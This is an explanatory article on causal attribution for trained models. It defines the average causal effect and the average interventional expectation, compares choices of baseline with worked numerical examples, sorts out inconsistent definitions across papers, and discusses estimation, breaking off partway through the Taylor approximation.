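# Average causal effect and average interventional expectation as measures of what drives a model's output

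## What it means for a variable to drive a model's output

The average causal effect and the average interventional expectation measure how much a variable influences the output of a trained model. Both come from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of changing something rather than which things tend to occur together. To compute them, one sets the variable to chosen values, runs the model each time, and averages the output over everything else that varies.

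For this purpose, a trained model is a function that takes a list of inputs, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and medical history, and returns an output, such as a probability of death. A learning algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of recorded examples. After training, the function is fixed, and anyone who has it can run it on any inputs, including combinations that no real patient has had.

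Attribution is the attempt to quantify how much each input contributed to the output. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019), which brought the average causal effect to neural networks, describes attribution as the effect of an input on the function's output and points out that this makes it a causal question. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) notes that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after one has specified what the input would have been instead.

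### Seeing a value and setting it

Collecting cases where an input takes a certain value and looking at the outputs can badly mislead us about what the input does, for a reason unrelated to neural networks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on her migraines, but her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats one and 12% on days when she doesn't. This is because eating a banana is normally evidence that she has a deficiency, and raises the probability of one from 20% to about 69%. If somebody else decides whether she eats a banana, without regard to her potassium, then the banana is no longer evidence of a deficiency,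 and her chance of a migraine is 26% whether or not she eats it.

E[y | x = α] is the mean of y among the cases where x happens to equal α. The interventional expectation, E[y | do(x = α)], is instead the mean of y when someone sets x to α from outside, regardless of what would normally determine x. Setting x this way is called an intervention and is written do(x = α).

For a function with several inputs the difference comes down to one term. Janzing and colleagues take an output y that depends on x₁, x₂ and x₃, where the three inputs correlate because they share a cause. Setting x₁ to α gives

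E[y | do(x₁ = α)] = ∫ E[y | x₁ = α, x₂, x₃] p(x₂, x₃) dx₂ dx₃

where p(x₂, x₃) describes how the other two inputs vary in general. Put p(x₂, x₃ | x₁ = α) in its place, which describes how they vary among cases where x₁ equals α, and the integral becomes E[y | x₁ = α]. So the merely observed mean mixes the influence of x₁ with that of whatever tends to accompany x₁. One detail of the formula is easy to miss: x₂ and x₃ keep their correlation with each other. The intervention cuts only the ties between them and x₁.

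### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes which variables determine which others, which we need to know to say exactly what an intervention changes. It consists of a set of variables, a function for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and unmodelled noise, and a probability distribution for the noise.

Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, illustrate this with a pavement. (Judea Pearl, the second author, devised much of this framework.) Five equations describe the situation:

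- season = noise
- rain = a function of season and noise
- sprinkler = a function of season and noise
- wet = a function of rain, sprinkler and noise
- slippery = a function of wet and noise

We represent turning the sprinkler on by replacing the third equation with "sprinkler = on" and leaving the other four unchanged. Solving the new equations gives the consequences. Only the wetness and slipperiness of the pavement can change, because only they are downstream of the sprinkler. A passerby who sees the sprinkler running may conclude that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who has just turned it on can't conclude either from the fact that it is running.

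The equations have a direction, unlike those in ordinary algebra. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) gives the example of pushing a book across a desk. A harder push changes where the book ends up, but moving the book doesn't change how hard someone pushes it. The same joint probability distribution over push and position is compatible with either causal direction, so the distribution alone isn't enough to determine what an intervention would do.

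This causes a lot of trouble in the outside world. Galles and Pearl compare it to taking over a production plant after watching an expert run it, when some of the dials the expert consulted were out of view. A good result after an action may be due to the action or to the dial reading that prompted it. An event that both triggers an action and produces the response is a confounder, and much of causal inference deals with confounders that nobody recorded. Randomised trials avoid the problem by choosing at random who receives the drug.

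Most of this difficulty disappears with a trained model, because the analyst can set an input to any value and run the model instead of inferring from old records what would have happened. The analyst still has to decide how the other inputs should vary while that input is held fixed.

### A neural network as a causal model

A feedforward neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit computes a number from the units in the layer below, so the network is already a list of structural equations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues formalize this correspondence. The units are the variables, the network's arithmetic supplies the functions, and the noise determines the values of the inputs.

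The units between input and output, the hidden units, can then go. Take a toy network with inputs a, b and c, two hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = 2a
- h₂ = b²
- y = h₁ + h₂

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives y = 2a + b². The hidden units have dropped out, so a and b are now direct causes of y, and no arrow runs from c to y. In a deeper network, one repeats this substitution, starting at the output and replacing each layer with its formula in terms of the layer below until only inputs are left. The result is the same function the network computes.

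Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that no input causes another, though several may share unobserved causes. In images, their main case, neighbouring pixels have similar colours because the same object produced them, but painting one patch a different colour would not change the pixels next to it. Under this assumption, setting one input leaves the distribution of all the others unchanged. The intervention removes the input's usual causes, and its only remaining connection to the other inputs runs through the output. Because the output is an effect of all the inputs, it carries no influence back to them.

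Janzing and colleagues reach the same result by a different argument. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm, though the two normally match. An intervention changes the number but not the object, so how the object's features cause one another doesn't matter, and the only causal fact needed is that the inputs cause the output. This argument seems safer for a question strictly about the model. The assumption about images becomes necessary when an intervention on an input is meant to represent a change in the object itself, because such a change could alter other inputs too.

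There is more than one way to draw the line between the network and its surroundings. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) treats the layers and outputs as the model's variables and the particular input as given from outside, fixed for that run. This suits an explanation of a single output. An average over many inputs also needs a distribution for the inputs, so it is more convenient here to treat the inputs as variables determined by outside noise.

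### The prediction is not the outcome

Here, y is the model's output, not the real-world outcome that the model predicts. If a hospital's model estimates a patient's risk of death, y is that estimate, and whether the patient dies is a separate variable with its own causes.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, argue that the causes of a model's predictions should be kept separate from the causes of the true outcomes. If a model returns the same answer for every input, its predictions never vary even though the true outcomes do, so the two can't have the same causes. They add that the separation holds even for a model that is always right. For example, a classifier that predicts from a photograph whether a person is young computes its answer from the pixels, so the pixels cause the prediction. But they don't cause the person's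 age, which is instead one of the causes of the pixels.

A medical case shows how a variable's effect on a model's output can differ from its effect in the world. *Ten Quick Tips for Deep Learning in Biology* (2021) describes a comparison of several models that predicted the probability of death for patients with pneumonia. The neural network was the most accurate. When the researchers fitted a simpler, rule-based model to see what relationships their data contained, they found the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma doesn't help anyone survive pneumonia. Patients with a history of asthma had tended to receive more aggressive care, so their recorded outcomes were better, and the neural network had picked up the same pattern. Setting its asthma input to "yes" therefore lowers the predicted risk. An attribution method that reports this is correct about the model, though the result would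 be absurd as medical advice.

The same thing can happen with pixels. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan as cancerous because of the patient's eyeball, which had no part in causing the tumour.

Researchers rarely know the true causes in real data well enough to measure the gap, so Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 subscribers to a product and trained a model to predict who would renew. The model predicted a higher chance of renewal for customers who had reported more bugs. In the simulation, however, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal less likely. Customers who need the product more use it more, encounter more bugs, and are more likely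 to report them and to renew. Need was not one of the model's inputs, so bug reports served as a proxy for it.

Advertising spend is the stranger case, because it was among the three most important inputs to the prediction even though the formula that generated the renewals multiplies it by zero. Spending depended on how much a customer used the product and how recent the last upgrade was. The model had both as inputs, so no hidden cause was involved. But the training method favours simple models, and a model is simpler if it uses one input that summarises two others instead of both. A large score for advertising would be true of this model, but a company that raised its advertising budget because of that score would waste the money.

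Conversely, a real-world quantity can affect the prediction even when the model's input for it has no effect, because the quantity influences others that the model does use. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) makes this point, using "variable" only for the real-world quantity and "feature" for the model's input.

### The running example

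The toy network above is small enough for exact calculation. Let a, b and c be jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does every weighted sum of them), each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between a and c is 0.9, and b is independent of both. The model is

f = 2a + b²

and y is its output. The model receives c and ignores it.

One structural causal model that produces these inputs has a hidden common cause u, with u, b and two further noise terms e₁ and e₂ all independent and standard normal:

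- a = √0.9 · u + √0.1 · e₁
- c = √0.9 · u + √0.1 · e₂

In cases where c equals 2, u tends to be high, a averages 1.8, and the mean output is 2 × 1.8 + 1 = 4.6, where the 1 is the mean of b². Setting c to 2 instead removes the second equation but keeps the first, so a still averages 0 and the mean output is 1, the same as before the intervention. Janzing and colleagues give a starker example, in which f = x₁ and x₂ is a perfect copy of x₁, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observing x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1, but setting x₂ to 1 leaves it at ½.

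A learning algorithm might easily have produced 2c + b² instead, much as the subscription model came to rely on advertising. The outputs of the two functions correlate at about 0.93 on inputs like these. A useful attribution must still differ between the two, because 2c + b² depends only on b and c, while the original function depends only on a and b.

It seems clear that c should score zero, because changing c alone never changes the output, however closely the two move together in the data. Scoring a and b is harder. Raising a by one unit always adds 2 to the output, but the effect of changing b depends on its starting and ending values. Raising b from 0 to 1 adds 1, raising it from 1 to 2 adds 3, and raising it from −1 to 1 adds nothing. It isn't clear from the formula whether a or b matters more, or by how much. Even the effect of a single value of b depends on what it is compared with.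 When b is 0, its term b² is also 0, which might count as no contribution. But b² averages 1, so the output is on average lower than usual when b is 0, which might count as a negative effect.

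## The definitions and the baseline

When an input has only two possible values, there is only one comparison to make. The average causal effect of a yes-or-no input x, coded as 1 and 0, is

E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

The average causal effect of a yes-or-no input is the model's mean output with that input set to "yes" in every record, minus its mean output with the input set to "no" in every record. Suppose a pneumonia model's mean predicted risk is 8% with asthma set to "yes" for every patient and 12% with it set to "no". The average causal effect of asthma on the prediction is then −4 percentage points. A drug trial estimates the same kind of difference, the mean outcome if everyone took the drug minus the mean outcome if nobody did.

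Blood pressure has no such natural pair of values. The formula works for any two blood pressures, but the answer depends on which two, just as raising b by one unit in the running example can add 1 or 3. The usual solution is to fix one value as the baseline and report the effect of every value of the input relative to it.

### The average causal effect of a value

Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the average causal effect (ACE) of setting x to α as

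ACE(α) = E[y | do(x = α)] − baseline

They call this number the causal attribution of x. It is defined for a particular value of the input, so a pulse of 60 and a pulse of 120 will generally have different ACEs. Plotting the interventional expectation against α gives the effect curve, and subtracting the baseline moves this curve up or down without changing its shape.

Their baseline is the mean height of the effect curve. They don't give it a name of its own, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive ACE*, who use ACEs in training image classifiers, call it the average interventional expectation (AIE):

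AIE = E_α[ E[y | do(x = α)] ]

There are two averages here. The inner one holds x at α and averages the output over the other inputs, which gives one point on the effect curve. The outer one averages over values of α, so it needs a distribution for those values, the intervention distribution. By default, Chattopadhyay and colleagues make it uniform between the input's lowest and highest values, and the AIE becomes

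AIE = 1/(high − low) · ∫ E[y | do(x = α)] dα

with the integral running from low to high. Their argument is that, without further information, whoever intervenes is equally likely to choose any value in the range. Of all continuous distributions on an interval, the uniform one has the greatest entropy, meaning roughly that it assumes the least about which value will come up. Someone who knows which interventions are likely can use that distribution instead.

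They also point out that this baseline gives the right answer for an input whose effect curve is flat. The mean of a flat curve equals its height, so the ACE is zero at every value.

It also follows that any input's ACEs average to zero over the intervention distribution. If some values of an input score above zero, others must score below it, so it makes no sense to say that the input as a whole has a positive ACE.

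The 2019 paper contradicts its own formula in a few places, which matters to anyone implementing it. The text describes the baseline as the input's average ACE, but with this baseline the average ACE is always zero. The explanation of the computation subtracts the curve from the baseline, whereas the formula subtracts the baseline from the curve, so following the explanation would reverse every sign. The pseudocode integrates the fitted curve over the input's range without dividing by the range's width. This makes no difference in the paper's flower-classification example, where every input runs from 0 to 1, but it would make the baseline four times too large for an input that runs from −2 to 2.

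### The running example

The model is f = 2a + b², which does not depend on c. Setting a to α does not change b, and b² averages 1, so the mean output is 2α + 1. Setting b to β leaves a with a mean of 0, so the mean output is β². Setting c to any value leaves the mean output at 1.

Let the intervention distribution for each input be uniform on [−2, 2]. The term 2α averages 0 over this range, so the AIE of a is 1. The AIE of b is ¼ ∫ β² dβ = ¼ · 16/3 = 4/3.

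| Input | Effect curve | AIE | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2α + 1 | 1 | 2α |
| b | β² | 4/3 | β² − 4/3 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Compared with setting a at random within its range, setting it to 2 raises the mean output by 4 and setting it to −2 lowers the mean output by 4. The ACE of b is −4/3 at b = 0, crosses zero at about b = ±1.15 and reaches 8/3 at both ends of the range. The ACE of c is zero everywhere, even though c is correlated with a.

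The AIE column does not show which inputs matter. The model depends heavily on a and not at all on c, yet both have an AIE of 1. Changing the model to 200a + b² would multiply a's influence by 100 but leave its AIE at 1, because the positive and negative values of a still cancel. Adding 10 to every output would raise all three AIEs by 10 without changing any input's effect.

This is because an AIE is a level of the output, not a difference between two levels. If the model ignores an input, that input's AIE always equals the model's mean output, since setting the input changes nothing. For other inputs, the AIE can be above, below or equal to the mean output, depending partly on the input's range. If a ran from 0 to 2 instead, its AIE would be 3.

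Ranking by AIE would put b first and leave a and c tied. But b's lead disappears if each input's values are drawn from its own distribution, because the mean of β² is then 1 and all three AIEs equal 1. In any model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, averaging any input's effect curve over that input's own distribution gives the model's mean output. Learning about an input's influence therefore requires looking at how far its effect curve departs from the AIE.

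### Comparing baselines

The AIE is one possible baseline. Integrated gradients also requires choosing a baseline, because it explains an output by tracking how the model responds as its input moves from a reference input to the actual one. The forum post *Interpretability* calls the reference a free parameter and considers both zero and the mean over the training data.

Candidates for the ACE's baseline include the AIE under a uniform distribution, the AIE under the input's own distribution, the interventional expectation at a fixed reference value, a point on the model's decision boundary, and the output with no intervention. The table below applies them to the running example. For the decision boundary, suppose someone uses the model to answer "yes" whenever its output exceeds 2, so an output of exactly 2 is neutral.

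| Baseline | a = 1 | b = 0 | b = 1.1 | c, any value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIE, uniform on [−2, 2] | 2 | −1.33 | −0.12 | 0 |
| AIE, input's own distribution | 2 | −1 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Reference value 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Reference value 2 | −2 | −4 | −2.79 | 0 |
| Neutral output of 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.79 | −1 |
| No intervention | 2 | −1 | 0.21 | 0 |

Setting b to 0 scores −4/3, −1 or 0 under the three most obvious choices of baseline. Setting b to 1.1 lowers the output according to the uniform AIE and raises it according to the AIE under b's own distribution. Both results are correct because they compare b = 1.1 with different baselines. But in every row, b = 1.1 scores 1.21 more than b = 0. The baseline determines where zero lies on the effect curve, and therefore which values count as raising the output, but it doesn't affect the difference between the scores of any two values of the same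 input.

#### Uniform or as in the data

A uniform intervention distribution weights every value in its range equally, whether it is common or nobody has ever had it, so the baseline can depend a lot on where the range ends. If b ran from −3 to 3 instead of from −2 to 2, its AIE would rise from 4/3 to 3, and the ACE of b = 1.5 would fall from 0.92 to −0.75.

A single extreme record can stretch the range this way in real data. In *Robust and interpretable unit level causal inference in neural networks*, Jin, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict myopia in children. Two of its inputs measure the curvature of the cornea, with listed ranges of 38 to 71 and 38 to 183. If nearly all the children are below 71 on the second measurement too, a uniform distribution over its range puts about 77% of the weight on values that hardly any child has. The baseline would then mostly reflect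 the network's output on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

Averaging over the input's own distribution avoids this. The ACE then compares the mean output at this value with the mean output at a value drawn from an ordinary case. But the baseline then depends on the population, so a hospital with older patients would get a different zero point for age from the same model. A uniform distribution makes more sense when someone could set the input anywhere in its range, as with the settings of a machine.

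The choice also affects whether the scores add up. Some attribution methods require the inputs' scores to sum to the difference between the actual output and a reference output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues drop this requirement because, they argue, they are measuring each input's causal strength, not building a linear approximation of the network. In the running example, the output at a = 1 and b = 0 is 2, which is 1 above the mean output. The ACEs under the inputs' own distributions are 2, −1 and 0, which sum to 1, but under the uniform distribution the ACEs sum to 2/3. For a model that multiplies inputs together, the equality will generally fail under both distributions.

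#### A fixed reference value

Instead of averaging the curve, one can subtract its height at a single point x*, which gives

ACE(α) = E[y | do(x = α)] − E[y | do(x = x*)]

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, define the ACE this way. Vineeth Balasubramanian worked on both this paper and the 2019 one, so the difference doesn't come from rival schools of thought. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also allow for this definition, suggesting that one could use knowledge of the subject to choose a significant point as the reference.

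A fixed reference value seems the best baseline when the input has a value that everyone would recognise as the absence of something, such as a drug dose of zero. "Predicted risk is 3 points higher than with no drug" is easier to understand than a comparison with the average over all doses. Without such a value, the choice of reference is arbitrary and can change the scores a great deal. Moving the reference for b from 0 to 2 changes the score of b = 0 from 0 to −4, and no value in the range then scores above zero.

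The effect curve's height at the mean input generally differs from the AIE, which is the curve's average height over the input's distribution. For b, the mean is 0 and the curve's height there is 0, but the AIE is 1. The two are equal only in special cases, such as when the curve is a straight line.

The AIE version does not reduce to the two-valued formula at the start of this section, which has a fixed reference of x = 0, even when an input has only two values. With asthma set to "yes" and "no" equally often, the AIE is 10%, and the ACEs are −2 points for "yes" and +2 for "no", each half the size of the original effect. If only a tenth of patients have asthma and the intervention distribution follows the data, the AIE is 11.6%, and the ACEs are −3.6 and +0.4 points. In both cases, subtracting the ACE for "no" from the ACE for "yes" gives the classical effect of −4 points.

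Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a different baseline for two-valued inputs. In one experiment, a network draws handwritten digits, and ten of its inputs are on-off switches for which digit to draw. For these switches, they subtract each pixel's mean brightness with the switch set to 0. For the continuous inputs, which can control properties like rotation and size, they keep the AIE as the baseline.

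#### The decision boundary

For a classifier, Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that an ideal baseline would be any point on the decision boundary, where the prediction is neutral. A score would then show whether a value pushes the model towards "yes" or "no", which is often what people want to know. They don't use this baseline because Kindermans and colleagues had found that attribution methods with a fixed reference point can produce different results when the inputs are merely shifted or rescaled.

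The running example suggests a more basic problem, which is that the boundary doesn't determine which of its points to use as the reference. The boundary 2a + b² = 2 is a curve with infinitely many points, including (a = 1, b = 0) and (a = −1, b = 2). The ACE of a is 2α − 2 if the reference value for a comes from the first point, and 2α + 2 if it comes from the second. Setting a to 0 would therefore count as pushing the output down in the first case and up in the second.

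Subtracting the neutral output, which is 2, from every effect curve avoids the need to choose a point, but it gives c a score of −1 at every value. That score arises because the model's mean output is 1, on the "no" side of the boundary, and has nothing to do with c. A baseline that isn't computed from the input's own effect curve can give a nonzero score to an input that the model ignores.

#### No intervention

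Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, compare an intervention with leaving the system alone. They work with probabilities of particular outcomes, given whatever evidence is available about the case. For a mean output and no evidence, their definition amounts to

E[y | do(x = α)] − E[y]

In the running example, using the mean output without intervention as the baseline is the same as using the AIE under the input's own distribution, because both baselines equal 1. The two baselines differ when inputs both correlate and interact. For example, a model that multiplies a by c has a mean output of 0.9, the correlation between a and c. Setting a to α removes that correlation, so c averages 0 and the mean output is 0 for any α. Every value of a therefore scores −0.9 against the no-intervention baseline and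 0 against the AIE.

The −0.9 is a real effect of intervening, because the output drops when a no longer moves with c. The drop is the same whichever value a is set to. Including it may be exactly right for someone deciding whether to take control of a variable, since that decision compares intervening with not intervening. But it adds a constant unrelated to the variable's value, which is a

problem if the question is what difference that value makes.

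Harradon and colleagues then average these effects over the variable's own distribution, given the evidence, and call the result the expected causal effect. With no evidence, the expected causal effects of a and b in the running example are both zero, because positive and negative effects cancel. The measure becomes informative when there is evidence about a particular case. For example, observing a high output makes high values of a more probable, so the average of 2α is positive.

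#### Doing without a baseline

The baseline only moves the curve up or down, so anything computed from the curve's slope doesn't depend on the baseline. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2021) trains a network so that an input's effect follows a shape an expert has specified in advance, such as a steady increase. The method compares the slopes of the network's effect and the expert's curve, not their heights. The stated reasons include that this removes the need to choose a baseline value and that experts more often know the shape of a relationship than its absolute level.

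Jin and colleagues do something similar for two of their inputs, the length of the eye and its refraction. They divide each input's range into ten groups and estimate the effect of moving from each group to the next, using the lower group as the reference each time. Adding up these effects gives a curve. For b in the running example, the effects of moving from −2 to −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Their running total, starting from 0, is 0, −3, −4, −3, 0. This is β² − 4, the same curve shifted to start at zero.

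### Is the baseline unbiased?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call their choice of baseline "unbiased and adaptive", but they don't define either property or prove that the baseline has it. Wang and colleagues later write that the AIE "has been demonstrated to be unbiased", citing only Chattopadhyay and colleagues' 2019 paper. Whether the claim is true depends on what "unbiased" means.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call an attribution biased if one input's score depends on the values of the other inputs. Their example is a model that multiplies its two inputs, y = ab, with (2, 2) as the reference point. The integrated gradients score for a is about 3.5 at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), although a is 3 in both. The ACE of a = 3 is the same in both cases, because the interventional expectation averages over b.

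So the ACE is unbiased in this sense because it averages over the other inputs. The baseline has little to do with it, since an ACE with a fixed reference value has the same property. It's also debatable whether "bias" is the right word. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 100 to the output when b is 100 but only 5 when b is 5, so a method that explains one particular output arguably should give a different score in each case. The ACE instead measures the average effect across cases.

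An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the quantity it estimates. A procedure for estimating the AIE from data can be biased or unbiased in this sense, but the AIE itself can't, because it is the quantity being estimated.

The uniform AIE also depends on arbitrary choices of range and scale for the input, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Suppose the running example's model received w = eᵃ instead of a and took its logarithm first. Its outputs would be the same, and the range from −2 to 2 for a would become a range from about 0.14 to 7.39 for w. But a uniform distribution over w gives more weight to high values of a, whose mean rises from 0 to about 1.07. The AIE then rises from 1 to about 3.15, and the ACE of a = 0 falls from 0 to about −2.15. Recording incomes in dollars rather than on a logarithmic scale would cause the same kind of disagreement. The AIE under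 the input's own distribution doesn't depend on the scale, because changing the scale doesn't change the probability of each case.

#### Shifting the inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also claim, correctly, that adding a constant to the inputs leaves the ACEs unchanged, provided that the model compensates for it. Suppose someone records b as b′ = b + 10, and the model computes (b′ − 10)² instead of b². Then b′ ranges from 8 to 12, the AIE is still 4/3, and b′ = 10 has the same ACE of −4/3 that b = 0 had. Rescaling the input, for instance from metres to centimetres, also leaves the ACEs unchanged if the model compensates.

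The AIE is unaffected by the shift only if its range moves with the data. If an analyst kept the intervals at −2 to 2, the AIE would jump to about 101. A fixed reference value fails in the same way. With the reference left at 0, the ACE of b′ = 10 would be −100, because b′ = 0 is now an extreme value. With the reference moved to 10, the ACE would be 0, as it was before the shift. The AIE's advantage is that software that reads the range from the data adjusts it automatically, whereas a default reference such as "all zeros" stays fixed.

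### Other meanings of ACE and AIE

Several papers use the same names for other quantities, and sometimes the difference is large enough to reverse a conclusion.

Jin and colleagues print the usual difference as the ACE of a two-valued input. For a continuous input, they print

ACE = 1/(high − low) · ∫ E[y | do(x = α)] dα

This is the AIE, which has no baseline. In the running example it would give a, b and c "effects" of 1, 4/3 and 1, so c, which the model ignores, would score the same as a. It also disagrees with their two-valued formula, which subtracts the two levels instead of averaging them. Their figures, however, plot what they call an average treatment effect, minus its own average, against the value of the input. If "average treatment effect" there means the interventional expectation, the curves are ACEs in the 2019 sense, and the printed formula is probably just missing a term.

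Other papers use a distance between probability distributions instead of the difference in means. In *Neural Networks Decoded*, Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024) replace some of an input's features with a preset value and compare the network's activations with and without the replacement. They convert both sets of activations into probabilities and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. They multiply this by the size of the change, average over inputs and call the result the average causal effect. They say the measure captures direction as well as magnitude, but the formula takes the absolute value of the change, so the direction is lost. They also use "baseline" to mean the preset value they put into the network, not an output level that they subtract.

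Zhou, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Speech World Model*, study a speech system made of linked modules, including one that classifies the speaker's emotion and one that classifies the type of utterance. To find the ACE of one module on another, they set the first module's output to each possible class in turn and measure the total variation distance between the second module's probabilities with and without the intervention. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which equals the share of probability that moved between classes. The ACE is the average of these distances over classes and recordings.

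Like Harradon and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues compare each intervention with no intervention, but they discard the sign before averaging. Suppose that every utterance is either a complaint or a statement, and that setting the emotion to "anger" raises the probability of a complaint from 0.2 to 0.4 in half of the recordings and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 in the other half. The mean change in the probability of a complaint is zero, but the mean distance is 0.2. The average ACE of about 24% that Zhou and colleagues report therefore means that interventions shift about 24% of the probability on average, not that they make any particular answer 24 points more likely.

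The abbreviation AIE is even less consistent. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (Tunyi, 2026) uses it for "average interventional effect". The paper approximates a forecasting model with a simpler one that divides past values into a few bins. The AIE is the average distance between the simpler model's original forecast and its forecast with one past value fixed to a chosen bin. A variable that the simpler model ignores therefore has an AIE of zero.

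Tunyi's importance score comes closer to using an average as the baseline, because it measures how far the forecast is from the mean forecast over all the bins. The paper states that this score equals the AIE averaged over the bins, but that isn't true in general. Suppose the forecast probability of a rise is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on whether the past value is in the low, middle or high bin. When the past value is in the middle bin, the forecast equals the mean of 0.5, so the distance is zero, but the average distance over the three bins is about 0.13.

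In research on the internal workings of language models, AIE usually means "average indirect effect". Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, use it to find which part of a small language model copies an answer from earlier in the text. They run the model on a sequence where copying works and record the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. They then insert that output into a run on a sequence where copying is impossible, and measure how much the probability of the target answer rises. The AIE is the average rise over many pairs of sequences. One head has an AIE of 0.91 and no other head has more than 0.08, which is strong evidence that this head does most of the copying.

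An average interventional expectation of 0.91 means only that the model's output averages 0.91 as the variable moves through its range. A variable that the model ignores could have the same expectation, so the figure is not evidence that a variable drives the output.

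## Computing the interventional expectation

The effect curves of the running example came from algebra. A trained network has far too many terms for that, so one has to estimate points on its effect curve by running the network. The obvious method is slow but dependable. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace it with a faster approximation that works well on some functions and very badly on others.

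### Setting the value in every row

The direct method needs a table of records, usually the training data. To estimate the interventional expectation of x at α:

1. Overwrite x with α in every row, leaving the other inputs as they are.
2. Run the model on every row.
3. Average the outputs.

With n rows, this gives

E[y | do(x = α)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(α, the other inputs of row i)

The other inputs in each row stay together, which preserves the correlations among them. This again assumes that no input causes another. In statistics, this average is called partial dependence. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that it applies to any model, because it only requires running the model.

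Each point on the curve takes n model runs, so curves for 20 inputs at 50 values each, with 10,000 rows, take 10 million runs. According to *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026), this brute-force approach is still the standard one in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The AIE can be estimated without the curve in only n runs, by giving each row its own random value of x, drawn from the intervention distribution, and averaging the outputs.

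#### How large the error is

If the rows are a random sample, the estimate is right on average, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by √n, as *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) sets out. The standard deviation is usually unknown, but it can be estimated from the same runs that give the mean, which *Foundations of Monte Carlo methods and stochastic simulations* (2022) calls a "magic trick". An interval of two standard errors either side of the mean has about 95% confidence.

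In the running example, f = 2a + b², setting a to 1 makes the output 2 + b², which has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is about 0.045, so the estimate will usually fall between 2.91 and 3.09. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rows.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that the direct estimate has a high variance because of the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that data become sparse when there are many inputs. This doesn't seem right, because the error of an average over n rows shrinks in proportion to 1/√n however many dimensions there are, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes about the same technique. More inputs could make the outputs vary more, but if a classifier returns a probability, its output lies between 0 and 1 and has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. With 10,000 rows, the standard error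 is therefore at most 0.005, whether the model has four inputs or a million.

The ACE is often more accurate than the interventional expectation if one uses the same rows for every value. Suppose b² averages 1.04 in the sample instead of 1. Every point on the curve for a is then 0.04 too high, but so is the AIE, so subtracting it removes the error. The curve for c is flat, so its ACE is exactly zero. With 1,000 fresh rows for each value, the points for c would scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and c would seem to have a small effect. When inputs interact, only part of the error cancels.

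#### Decision trees

Faster methods give the same answer for models built from decision trees. A tree divides the space of inputs into boxes and returns a constant in each. The average is therefore the sum, over the boxes compatible with α, of each box's constant times the share of rows whose other inputs fall inside it. Liu and colleagues compute these shares once and reuse them for every value of α, so the amount of computation grows with the number of rows plus the number of values, rather than their product. On a dataset of 400,000 rows, Wettenstein and colleagues compute the curves up to six times faster than Liu and colleagues' method, and up to five orders of magnitude faster than scikit-learn.

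An older shortcut for trees can give the wrong answer. At each split on an input other than x, it weights the two branches by how many training rows went each way. But below a split on x, those rows include only ones with similar values of x. The weights therefore reflect how the other inputs tend to vary with x, which an intervention should exclude. Liu and colleagues show that when inputs are correlated, the error can persist no matter how much data there is, and that two trees with identical predictions can get different results.

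### The Taylor shortcut

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also object that the direct method takes a pass through the whole training set for each value of each input. They replace those passes with a calculation at a single point.

Let μ be the list of the inputs' means after the intervention. Near μ, a smooth function is approximately

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + gᵀ(x − μ) + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ H (x − μ)

Here x stands for the whole list of inputs, g for the slopes of f at μ, and H for the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The Hessian's entry for each pair of inputs is the rate at which the slope along one input changes as the other moves.

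Now average both sides over the inputs. The difference x − μ averages to zero, so the middle term drops out. The products of differences in the last term average to the covariances, which make up a matrix C. What remains is

E[y | do(x = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(HC)

The trace, Tr(HC), is the sum of the second derivatives, each multiplied by the covariance of the same pair of inputs.

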